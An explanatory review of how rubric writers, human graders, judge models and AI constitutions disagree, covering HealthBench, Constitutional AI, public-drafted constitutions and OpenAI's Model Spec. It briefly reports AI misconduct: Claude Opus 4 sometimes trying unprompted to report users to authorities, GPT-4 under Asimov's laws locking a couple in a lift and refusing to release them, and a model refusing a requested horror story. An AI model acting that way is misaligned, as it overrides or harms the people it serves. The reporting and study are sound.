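The median cost was 25 cents to generate a rubric and half a cent to grade one fix. A developer can therefore generate three rubrics for a task for less than a dollar and review the tasks where the rubrics disagree. Someone who knows the software can then decide which criteria each task requires.

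### How closely rubric authors agree

Few experiments have had several people separately write a full rubric for the same task, so there is little direct evidence of how much human authors disagree. The large benchmarks tend to have people review one another's rubrics instead. For ResearchRubrics, one expert drafted the question and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. This probably improved the rubrics, but it left only one version of each. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work on 101 questions, or about 28 hours each, which helps explain why they didn't collect a second, independent set of rubrics.

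For PRBench, an independent expert read each finished rubric and marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that few criteria were wrong, but it doesn't show that the reviewing experts would have written the same ones. The emergency doctor in the headache example might well accept every criterion in the family doctor's rubric, including the painkiller dose and the penalty for a needless scan, and still prefer the other model.

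*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a direct test. In both nutrition and mathematics teaching, experts, ordinary users and five language models each wrote criteria for the same three scenarios. The experts wrote criteria about facts, often to prevent misconceptions that could harm someone later. The ordinary users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use, and the models wrote procedural checks of what the prompt asked for. The analysis was qualitative and the differences are between groups, so two nutrition experts may agree more closely with each other than either does with a patient.

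A group of AI agents wrote DoGBench's rubrics by researching each task, drafting criteria and arguing over them. For 21 tasks, Liu and colleagues compared these rubrics with criteria that the software's maintainers had written independently. The agents' rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria, but the maintainers' criteria covered only 59.8% of the agents'. If each criterion matches at most one in the other set, about 56% of all the distinct criteria appear in both.

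That is much higher than the 20% overlap between the two London hospital teams' lists of failures. However, the agents wrote longer lists, which makes it easier to cover someone else's. Their research agent could also search the internet and might have found the maintainers' documentation there, although it needed separate evidence for each criterion. Documentation for a known change in a program also leaves less room for opinion than a patient's treatment does. It's unclear whether the maintainers left out the other 40% of the agents' criteria because they forgot them or because they thought them unimportant.

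People's judgments can depend heavily on who wrote the rubric they use. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to choose the better of two answers. They chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. At least 31% of their choices must therefore have differed between the two sets of rubrics. Gemini also chose less accurately with Gemini's rubrics (54%) than with people's (83%).

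A closer match between criteria would not necessarily fix this, because a criterion that a person would also have written can still fail to make grades more accurate. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined model-written checklist items that had failed to bring automatic grades closer to people's. More than 85% were usable on inspection, and 77% of the usable ones overlapped with criteria people had written.

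### Physicians who apply the same criteria

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The published agreement figures for HealthBench physicians measure how much they disagree when applying the same written criteria, not how much they differ in the criteria they write.

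In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements, across 29,511 cases, of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so by chance they would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. Since nearly every case had two graders, kappa is roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, which is below the moderate range.

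Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and were divided over borderline ones.

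Rubric authors can fix missing information and ambiguous wording in the conversations, which are one cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high in conversations with these problems as in conversations without uncertainty. A physician who doesn't know whether the patient is pregnant, for example, may have to imagine the answer, as the car experts had to imagine how fast the pod was going. Real uncertainty in the medical evidence made no difference. But missing information and ambiguous wording accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better scenarios.

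Models agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another when grading with the same rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared verdicts on 3,000 examples from HealthBench using macro F1, which averages accuracy on "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. In PRBench, two human experts had a kappa of 0.59, and the best two judge models had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts. These results justify using a cheap model to apply a rubric, but they don't show that the rubric is right, because the agreement scores would look the same if its author had forgotten the most important criterion.

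Adding up scores for separate criteria can hide disagreement about each of them. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), several people graded students' answers to economics tasks. Their agreement on individual criteria was often well below 0.5, but their agreement on the total score was around 0.68 in some tasks, which the researchers consider tentatively acceptable. As with the car experts who reached level A by different routes, the differences partly cancelled out. The total may be enough for a teacher who only wants to rank students, but a developer deciding which fault to correct needs the verdicts on each criterion.

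### Edits that bring graders closer together

Several experiments test whether a better-written rubric reduces disagreement. They mostly compare a judge model with people, so they concern how graders apply an existing rubric.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models graded student essays and tests of how well models follow instructions. People used the original rubrics, while models used either the original or an edited version. Adding context and representative examples generally raised agreement between people and models, as did asking about each criterion separately to avoid order effects. More complex criteria tended to lower agreement, but simplifying the prompt did not always raise it.

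The effect depended on the model. For one set of essays, adding context, three examples and separate questions raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people's scores for quality of ideas from 0.47 to 0.55. The same changes lowered an open model's correlation on word choice from 0.55 to 0.51. Both models are now old, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with a current one. The choice of examples also matters. An example clarifies a criterion by showing one person's interpretation of it, and another author might have picked an example that supports the opposite interpretation.

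Sharma and colleagues found a smaller benefit from examples. Adding a few words of illustration to each criterion raised macro F1 between people and the judge model by between 0.01 and 0.04. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria instead lowered it by between 0.15 and 0.22. They suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria.

They also found that macro F1 was roughly 0.2 higher when the judge chose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" than when it could also choose "partially satisfied". Part of that gain comes from chance agreement, which is more common when there are fewer options. Removing the middle option also forces a firm verdict on the borderline answers that physicians disagree about.

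The largest effect came from what the rubric contained rather than how it was worded. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Each rubric contained the official answer, if the examiners had published one, and usually criteria with defined levels. For 12 questions, Lin removed the criteria first and then the official answer as well.

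| What the judge models received | Agreement (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer sharply reduced agreement and raised the average score by 7 percentage points. The title credits the rubric, but nearly all of the effect came from the official answer.

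This result applies to exam questions with an official answer, which doesn't exist for a reply to a worried person with a headache. An author could add a model answer to the rubric, which would probably make the judges agree, but the emergency doctor and the family doctor would write different model answers. The judge models in Lin's experiment agreed with one another and recognised the official answers, but there were no human graders, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher would have given the same marks.

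Where no official answer exists, the choice of judge can affect a close result. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three research agents on 65 questions with weighted criteria from AI researchers. Using the same rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored Google's agent above OpenAI's, but the lead was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003, versus p = 0.219 with Gemini). The benchmark's creators had used an older Claude model, which scored OpenAI's agent 0.01 higher than Google's. The two newer judges disagreed on 28% of criteria requiring critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those requiring a list or depth.

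Some judge models may barely respond to the rubric. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), judges graded university-level mathematical proofs under a general expert rubric and again under one written for the course, and the scores barely changed. One judge gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs an average of 0.93 with the first rubric and 0.91 with the second. The researchers conclude that the judges relied mainly on their existing standards for a good proof. Similar scores under two rubrics are therefore weak evidence that the rubrics agree, unless the developer has checked that the judge's verdicts change when a criterion does.

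### Clearer criteria without human labels

Developers often use a panel of judge models and treat their disagreements as a sign that the rubric is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (October 2026) tested whether clarifying the rubric where judges disagree improves the grades. They had five judges from three companies apply each rubric one criterion at a time. A language model then rewrote only the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons but no human grades.

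For summaries of news articles, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65 when the model rewrote the disputed criteria. Alpha hardly changed when the model rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, so the judges became more consistent because the disputed criteria were chosen. Their agreement with human experts did not improve, as the rank correlation changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

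The judges may have shared an interpretation that the experts did not have in mind, as the copyright coders could have with "research or study". Han and Kim's experiment can't rule out a small improvement, but it doesn't support using agreement among judges instead of asking people.

On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't even make the judges more consistent. Their agreement with the physicians fell by 0.023 in macro F1, though the drop could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The lack of improvement may be because none of the rewritten criteria had suitable examples to attach. Another possible reason is that most of the physicians' own disagreements depended on the particular conversation, and a clearer criterion can't supply a fact that the conversation left out.

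### Authors who change their criteria as they grade

Rubric authors don't always agree with their own earlier criteria either. Researchers call it "criteria drift" when people revise their standards once they start reading answers. To study it, Szymanski and colleagues had experts, ordinary users and language models write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's answer. Experts added criteria when they noticed errors and ordinary users added them when they noticed gaps, but the language models did neither.

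The criteria of all three groups also became more alike in the second round, because everyone wrote about features of the answer in front of them. This similarity is a poor reason to trust the criteria more. If the answer never mentions a drug allergy, people who base their criteria on it may agree closely but all leave out a criterion about allergies.

People who evaluate models professionally also revise their criteria. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) studied 15 practitioners at one company as they tested their criteria on real outputs. Some made a criterion more precise, while others broadened it to cover more cases. Some added exclusions or if-then rules.

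There is a good argument for letting authors change a rubric after reading a model's answer, because nobody can foresee every mistake a model will make, and a rubric that ignores a dangerous mistake is worse than one that changed halfway through. In the headache example, the family doctor may have added the penalty for a needless brain scan only after reading Model A's answer. Without that penalty, Model A would have scored 36% instead of 14%. But if the doctor had started with Model B, the new penalty might have been for failing to say when to see a doctor. The model whose answer the author reads first can therefore end up with more penalties aimed at it.

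Gerek and colleagues avoid this by having the agent finish the rubric before the judge sees any proposed fix, but the rubric then misses faults that only a real attempt would reveal. The agents that wrote the DoGBench rubrics did look at attempts, comparing several anonymous versions of the documentation side by side. A difference between versions became a criterion only if the agents found separate evidence that it mattered to readers. They also recorded needs that none of the versions met, which an author who only reacts to the attempts would probably overlook.

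Human authors could work in much the same way, each first writing criteria based on the prompt, then revising them together against answers from several models. If they change a criterion, they also have to grade the earlier answers again, or two models will have scores from different versions of the rubric. Regrading is affordable with a judge model that costs half a cent per answer, but a team that relies on physicians may be tempted to skip it.

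## Constitutions for AI written and interpreted by different people

Unlike a rubric, a constitution sets out general principles for all of a model's answers. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in 2023. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Developers may write different principles even when they all want a helpful and harmless model, and people who read the same principle may prefer different answers.

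### How a constitution trains a model

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. Suppose a user wants a message that will frighten a former flatmate into repaying a loan. In the first stage, a model that follows almost any instruction writes the message. A copy of the model then criticises the message under a principle drawn at random from the constitution, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and the original model rewrites it. The models repeat this several times, each time with a new random principle, and the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.

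In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the new model for answers like the ones the judge picked.

People write the principles, but a judge model interprets them. The judge sees only one principle at a time, so nobody has to decide which takes priority when they conflict, and the trained model ends up with a compromise that nobody wrote down. For example, if the judge draws "as helpful to the user as possible", it may prefer the frightening message, but if it draws the principle about threats, it will probably prefer a polite reminder.

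### A constitution written by the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared Anthropic's constitution with one they drew from the American public. They asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on one another's statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals.

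The researchers then looked for statements with support across the whole sample. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in both groups. After merging and rewording, the public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

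Huang and colleagues reported "roughly 50% overlap in concepts" but didn't say what the 50% was a share of. If half of the 95 ideas on each list also appear on the other, the lists share about 48 of some 142 distinct ideas, an overlap of 33% by the measure used for hazard lists. If half of all the distinct ideas are shared, two thirds of each list appears on the other. Matching ideas also took judgement. For example, the researchers counted a public principle against sexual harassment as a borderline match for one of Anthropic's against "harassing" responses.

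| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and aggression | One principle | One principle in the same words |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Three principles | None |
| Offence to non-Western audiences | Four principles | None |
| Suitability for children | One principle | None |
| People with disabilities | None | One principle |
| Balanced information on all sides | None | One principle |
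| Creativity | None | One principle |

The two lists were not fully independent, because the researchers started the vote with 21 statements as examples for participants, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference among 275 statements. But at least five of the seven reappear almost unchanged in the public constitution, including the principles on threats and on torture, so the researchers supplied part of the overlap.

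The starting statements also help explain some of the gaps in the public constitution. One was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice, and another was that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Neither was included, presumably because too few people in one or both groups agreed. The public seems to have considered these ideas and declined them, whereas the principle about children may be missing because nobody proposed it.

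The researchers also shaped the result through their editing, removing "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of doing so. That reason no longer holds for models that can send emails and use websites. He et al. cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried, without explicit instruction from the company, to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral behaviour. A new drafting exercise would have to ask the public whether an AI should report illegal activity.

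### Contradictory proposals

He and colleagues list several pairs of proposals from the project that they consider contradictory, including these:

- "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not have human emotions".
- "AI should always be intensely honest" and "AI should always take people's feelings into account".
- A proposal to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and a proposal not to train AI on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion).
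- A proposal to put the common good above individual preferences, and a proposal to put individual liberty above collective welfare.

Only the first pair comes close to a strict contradiction. A tactful doctor can usually follow both statements in the second pair, and in the third, someone who objects to DEI programmes may still want a chatbot to accept everyone. The fourth pair does conflict, but both statements were among the researchers' own 21, so the conflict isn't evidence that the public is confused.

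The consensus rule kept both sides of the fourth pair out of the constitution. It could not remove conflicts between principles that are each popular, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm, and Huang et al. say they left such trade-offs to the model. It also let through principles too vague to disagree with. He et al. single out "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable", which almost anyone can support because each reader supplies their own meaning.

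### How much the choice of constitution mattered

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When people compared the models' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, the largest gap was 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of the time.

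That is a small difference for two documents with so many different principles. Earlier research summarised in *C3AI* (2025) found that training on a few general principles about what is good for humanity also produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. Much of a model's general harmlessness may therefore depend little on exactly which principles are listed.

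The wording mattered more for particular requests. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other declined to take a view. The researchers designed such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often an ordinary user would notice a difference. But they do show how a principle can go wrong, since the people who voted against scary answers may well have been thinking of a chatbot that frightens its users rather than one that refuses to write horror stories.

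### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts, rather than vote on abstract principles. They also explained their choices, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote rubric items of their own. A "Model Spec Ranker", based on GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

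On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often participants agreed with one another, since no single ranking can match people who contradict each other. It also measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the result depends on which model does the ranking.

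OpenAI then derived changes to the Spec from the same responses in two ways. A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, while a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. Two versions of the automated process, one reading conversations in large batches and the other one at a time, produced largely the same proposals. Both used the same ranker, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a different model or a second researcher would have proposed the same changes.

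OpenAI adopted some of the proposals but did not show the final wording to the people who had ranked the answers, so nobody knows whether they would recognise the new rules as what they meant.

### Five models that judged the same rules

A model can apply even a finished constitution in ways its writers didn't expect. He et al. gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They then asked it to operate a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby despite a lockdown, GPT-4 shut them in the lift for their own safety. It still refused to open the doors after being told that 16 hours had passed and that one of them was crying. Most people would call this imprisonment, but the first law's clause about inaction could be used to justify it.

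To measure such differences, He and colleagues used five openly available models from Alibaba, Meta and Google as judges. They turned Anthropic's principles into 56 rules of the form "Your response must..." and asked each judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

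| Rule (shortened) | Conversations without consensus |
|---|---|
| Clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 94% |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 86% |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 24% |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 21% |

Five judges who tossed coins would also fail to reach a consensus 94% of the time, but the actual judges weren't necessarily guessing. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with equality, so a judge has to decide whether a good answer about a spreadsheet breaks the rule by not mentioning equality. The judges could only answer yes or no, and much of their disagreement may have been about how to answer when a rule doesn't apply. Under Anthropic's original wording, a judge picks the better of two answers, so the spreadsheet answer wouldn't fail, but the judge would still have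 to choose on irrelevant grounds.

Judges have conventions for reading unclear laws, and He and colleagues adapted 12 of them. A "narrow" reading is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, and a "broad" one on what the author wanted to achieve. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though by different amounts and not for every rule.

The researchers then told all five judges to use the same convention. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations for the five most disputed rules:

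| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Broad | Narrow | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

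A shared convention usually helped, but no single one worked best for every rule. The last column overstates how well the method works, because it reports the best convention, chosen after the results were known. Even with this advantage, an entropy of 0.55 is equivalent to the judges splitting four to one in about three quarters of the conversations and agreeing in the rest. Switching between broad and narrow readings often reversed a model's verdict, so a developer who imposes a convention for consistency is also choosing what the rule means.

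### Rules rewritten for consistency

He and colleagues also had a language model rewrite five of the rules. A single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, then applied each version under all 12 conventions.

| Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, family and property | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
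| "respect" freedom of thought | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three changes turn a duty into a prohibition. That probably explains much of the improvement, because an answer such as a soup recipe doesn't oppose slavery but clearly doesn't condone it. The change also weakens the rule. If a student asks how Roman owners punished their slaves and the model lists the punishments without comment, the answer arguably breaks the original rule but complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though they were less sure about this rule than about the other four.

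Another rewriting method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include at least one original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but their agreement means little if the requirement is a bad one. The human reviewers rejected this version, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to check the final wording.

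The researchers did not test the new rules on the panel of five judge models, and their results suggest that this omission matters. The rule on equality was one of the most stable when Qwen2.5-32B read it in 12 ways, with an entropy of no more than 0.03, but the five models disagreed about it more than about any other rule. The researchers rewrote the rules on torture and freedom of thought because Qwen's readings of them varied, yet these were among the rules the five models agreed on most. A developer who tests a rule by having one model reread it may therefore fix the wrong rules.

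### The same principles combined differently

Most real requests involve several principles at once. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge's choices depend on the way it combines them. The study started with records of which of two answers people had preferred. A language model proposed principles that might explain these preferences, then voted under each principle on each pair of answers, choosing A, B or "not applicable". An "executor" made the final choice. One executor was a language model that read the constitution and chose an answer directly. Another took a majority of the votes, and a third, called priority vote, followed the applicable principle that had been most accurate in earlier comparisons.

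Suppose a constitution favours answers that are accurate, brief and friendly. Answer A is more accurate, and answer B is briefer and friendlier. B wins a majority vote by two to one, but A wins under priority vote if accuracy has the best record. Both results follow the constitution, because it doesn't rank the principles.

Inter-executor agreement is the share of comparisons on which two executors choose the same answer, with no correction for chance. Clifford and colleagues averaged it over 18 combinations of datasets and models. They also tried an improved procedure that discarded weak principles early and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where those principles had failed.

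| Executors compared | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Language model and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

With two possible answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so 73.4% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.47. The first two rows overstate the effect of combination, though, because the language model also rereads the principles instead of using the recorded votes. The two voting rules use identical votes but still disagreed on about one comparison in six, and that disagreement comes entirely from the missing ranking.

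None of these executors was especially good at predicting what people had chosen. With the original principles, the language model was right 64.5% of the time and majority vote 60.7%. With the improved principles, the language model was right 65.5% of the time and majority vote 64.6%. A developer with the improved principles could therefore use a simple vote that anyone can check and lose only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

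Changing the model that applies each principle also changed the votes. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer about 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to real differences in interpretation. But a single model repeating the task gave the same vote only 80.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models could be due to this inconsistency. Improving the principles barely reduced the disagreement between models.

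The models also wrote different constitutions from the same records, yet these predicted people's choices about equally well. A developer therefore can't use accuracy to tell which set of principles people had in mind.

### Models that share a specification

Models trained on the same specification can behave differently, which suggests that the specification does not settle what they should do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models on scenarios that force a choice between values. In the scenarios where their responses differed most, all five models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as in the rest. The paper traces this to direct conflicts between principles in the Spec. In some scenarios, the models responded in very different ways and all were judged to comply with the Spec.

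The researchers also had three leading models grade whether responses complied with the Spec. The models agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted its principles and wording differently, much as judge models with a shared rubric do. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing Buyl and colleagues, points out that human annotators also have to use their own discretion in ranking answers when principles conflict or give too little guidance.

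Disagreement between models can show, with little effort, where a specification may need revision. A developer can run several models on thousands of scenarios and send those on which the models disagree to the people who wrote the specification. But not every difference needs a new rule. If one model answers a question about grief with practical advice and another with sympathy, both answers may be acceptable, and a specification that allowed only one would be worse.

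### Decided cases as a supplement to principles

Courts deal with vague laws partly by following earlier decisions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI developers should likewise combine principles with decided cases. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that general words have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. People who write rules can't remove the fringe by writing more carefully, because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't yet decided what they would want in them.

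Cases also help when the people writing a constitution disagree. Two people may never agree on a definition of fairness but still agree that a particular answer was unfair. Researchers at the University of Washington have begun to build a collection of cases on this basis. They took legal questions from an online forum and had experts compare possible AI responses, ranging from a refusal to specific advice. The experts also explained which facts would change their minds, such as whether many of a mobile game's users were minors. A language model then varied those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judged the responses.

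For example, the principle about scary answers could come with two decisions, one that a horror story is acceptable for an adult who asks for it, and another that the same story is not acceptable for a six-year-old at bedtime. These would have prevented the refusal described above, but they don't settle what to do for a 12-year-old. One reader may think the decisions depend on age, while another may think they depend on whether the user asked to be frightened. Caputo accepts that a model still needs its own understanding of a value to apply the decisions to new cases, but expects the results to be more predictable.

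That expectation needs testing. When Caputo described the Washington project, its researchers had not yet used the collection to train a model. A fair experiment would be to give several judge models the same principles with and without decided cases, then compare their verdicts on new cases that the authors had decided separately. Whoever selects the cases also gains influence, as people who write rubric examples do. But people who disagree with a published decision can at least identify exactly what they object to.

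### Differences in values and mistakes

All these remedies aim to reduce disagreement, but some disagreement isn't a fault. When the ammonia analysts gave different figures for how often a pipe breaks, at most one could be right. No measurement, however, can show whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. The two groups in the public exercise disagreed strongly about this and about whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

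Caputo objects that a collective constitution applies the majority's principles to everyone, including people who voted against them. The consensus rule reduces this problem because it excludes any statement that one group rejects. But users can still ask about disputes that the constitution leaves out. When someone asks whether a city should demolish homes to build a hospital, the model has to respond in some way, and its response depends on its training. A reader who sees only the 75 agreed principles would not know that the public had been divided.

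OpenAI likewise focused on preferences its participants shared. It acknowledges that their disagreements reveal trade-offs and cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that future work could set several defaults for people with different values. Several defaults seem right for political tone or how explicit a story may be, but they work less well when an answer affects someone other than the user. For example, the flatmate who owes money has an interest in the principle about threats, whatever settings the lender prefers.

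Developers therefore need to know which kind of disagreement they have. They can ask people who ranked the answers differently to explain why, supply any missing facts, and let them rank again. The difference may disappear if one participant preferred an answer because they believed a false medical claim. But clearer wording won't resolve a disagreement between people who accept the same facts and still differ on whether a chatbot should criticise someone's beliefs unasked.

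Votes alone can't support this kind of check. He and colleagues complain that AI constitutions lack the record of debate that helps courts interpret a law. Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes and showed how they merged the statements, but they didn't require participants to give reasons. OpenAI has since collected reasons as well as rankings. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released *CoVal*, a dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics drawn from the public, so a developer can examine why people preferred an answer. The rubrics also predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build them. A specification could include such reasons beside each disputed rule, including those of people whose views were rejected.

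## What overlap between teams says about the hazards they all missed

When two teams disagree, someone can investigate the difference, but a hazard that both teams missed leaves no difference to investigate. The number of hazards that both found still gives some information about how many they both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population when they can't catch every animal.

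### An estimate from two lists

Suppose a biologist catches n₁ fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The next day the biologist catches n₂ fish, and m of them have marks. If the fish have mixed well, the marked share of the second catch should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake, which holds N fish:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Rearranging this gives N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For hazards, one team's list takes the place of the marked fish. In the London hospital study, each team listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists. Team 2 therefore found 34% of Team 1's failures. If it also found 34% of all the failures that could happen, the total is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The two teams listed 83 distinct failures, so they missed about 64. (The omitted doses in the hospitals' incident reports confirm that they missed some.)

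With only 17 shared failures, this estimate has a standard error of about 23 from chance alone. The total could be from roughly 100 to 190, so the teams could have missed fewer than 20 failures or more than 100.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the two British defence contractors. Without the optional extras, it gives an estimated total of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards at the midpoint and 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9 at the end. The contractors had found 46 distinct hazards by the end, so the estimate implies that they had missed about one. The estimate fell by about a third between the two points, but the danger of the equipment probably had not. The lists and the auditor had changed, so the estimate depends partly on how people divide and pair the entries.

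### Assumptions and the direction of error

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that whoever compares the lists matches the hazards correctly. Unequal difficulty is the hardest of these problems to avoid, but its effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose two teams, working without communicating, look for hazards in a process that has 100. Half are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other half are obscure, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each one. Each team finds about 45 obvious hazards and 5 obscure ones, or 50 in total. The number found by both teams is about 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 hazards, instead of the actual 100.

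In general, if the teams find average shares p₁ and p₂ of the hazards, the estimate will be about

N / (1 + c / (p₁ × p₂))

where c is the covariance between the two teams' chances of finding each hazard. It is positive when the same hazards are easy for both teams, and the estimate is then too low. It is negative when each team tends to find what the other overlooks, for example because one consists of pharmacists and the other of nurses, and the estimate is then too high.

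| Problem | Error in the estimated total |
|---|---|
| The same hazards are easy for both teams | Too low |
| The teams talk, or copy from the same template | Too low |
| The teams specialise in different kinds of hazard | Too high |
| Someone matches entries that describe different hazards | Too low |
| Someone fails to match entries that describe the same hazard | Too high |
| Some entries are not real hazards, or exist at only one plant | Too high |

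The estimated total can change a great deal depending on what counts as a match. The two workshops at the warfarin clinic listed 61 and 72 risks. Counting only the 17 full matches gives an estimated total of 258 risks, and adding the 11 partial matches lowers it to 157. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out, but nobody can tell from the lists whether they have.

### Tests on documents with known defects

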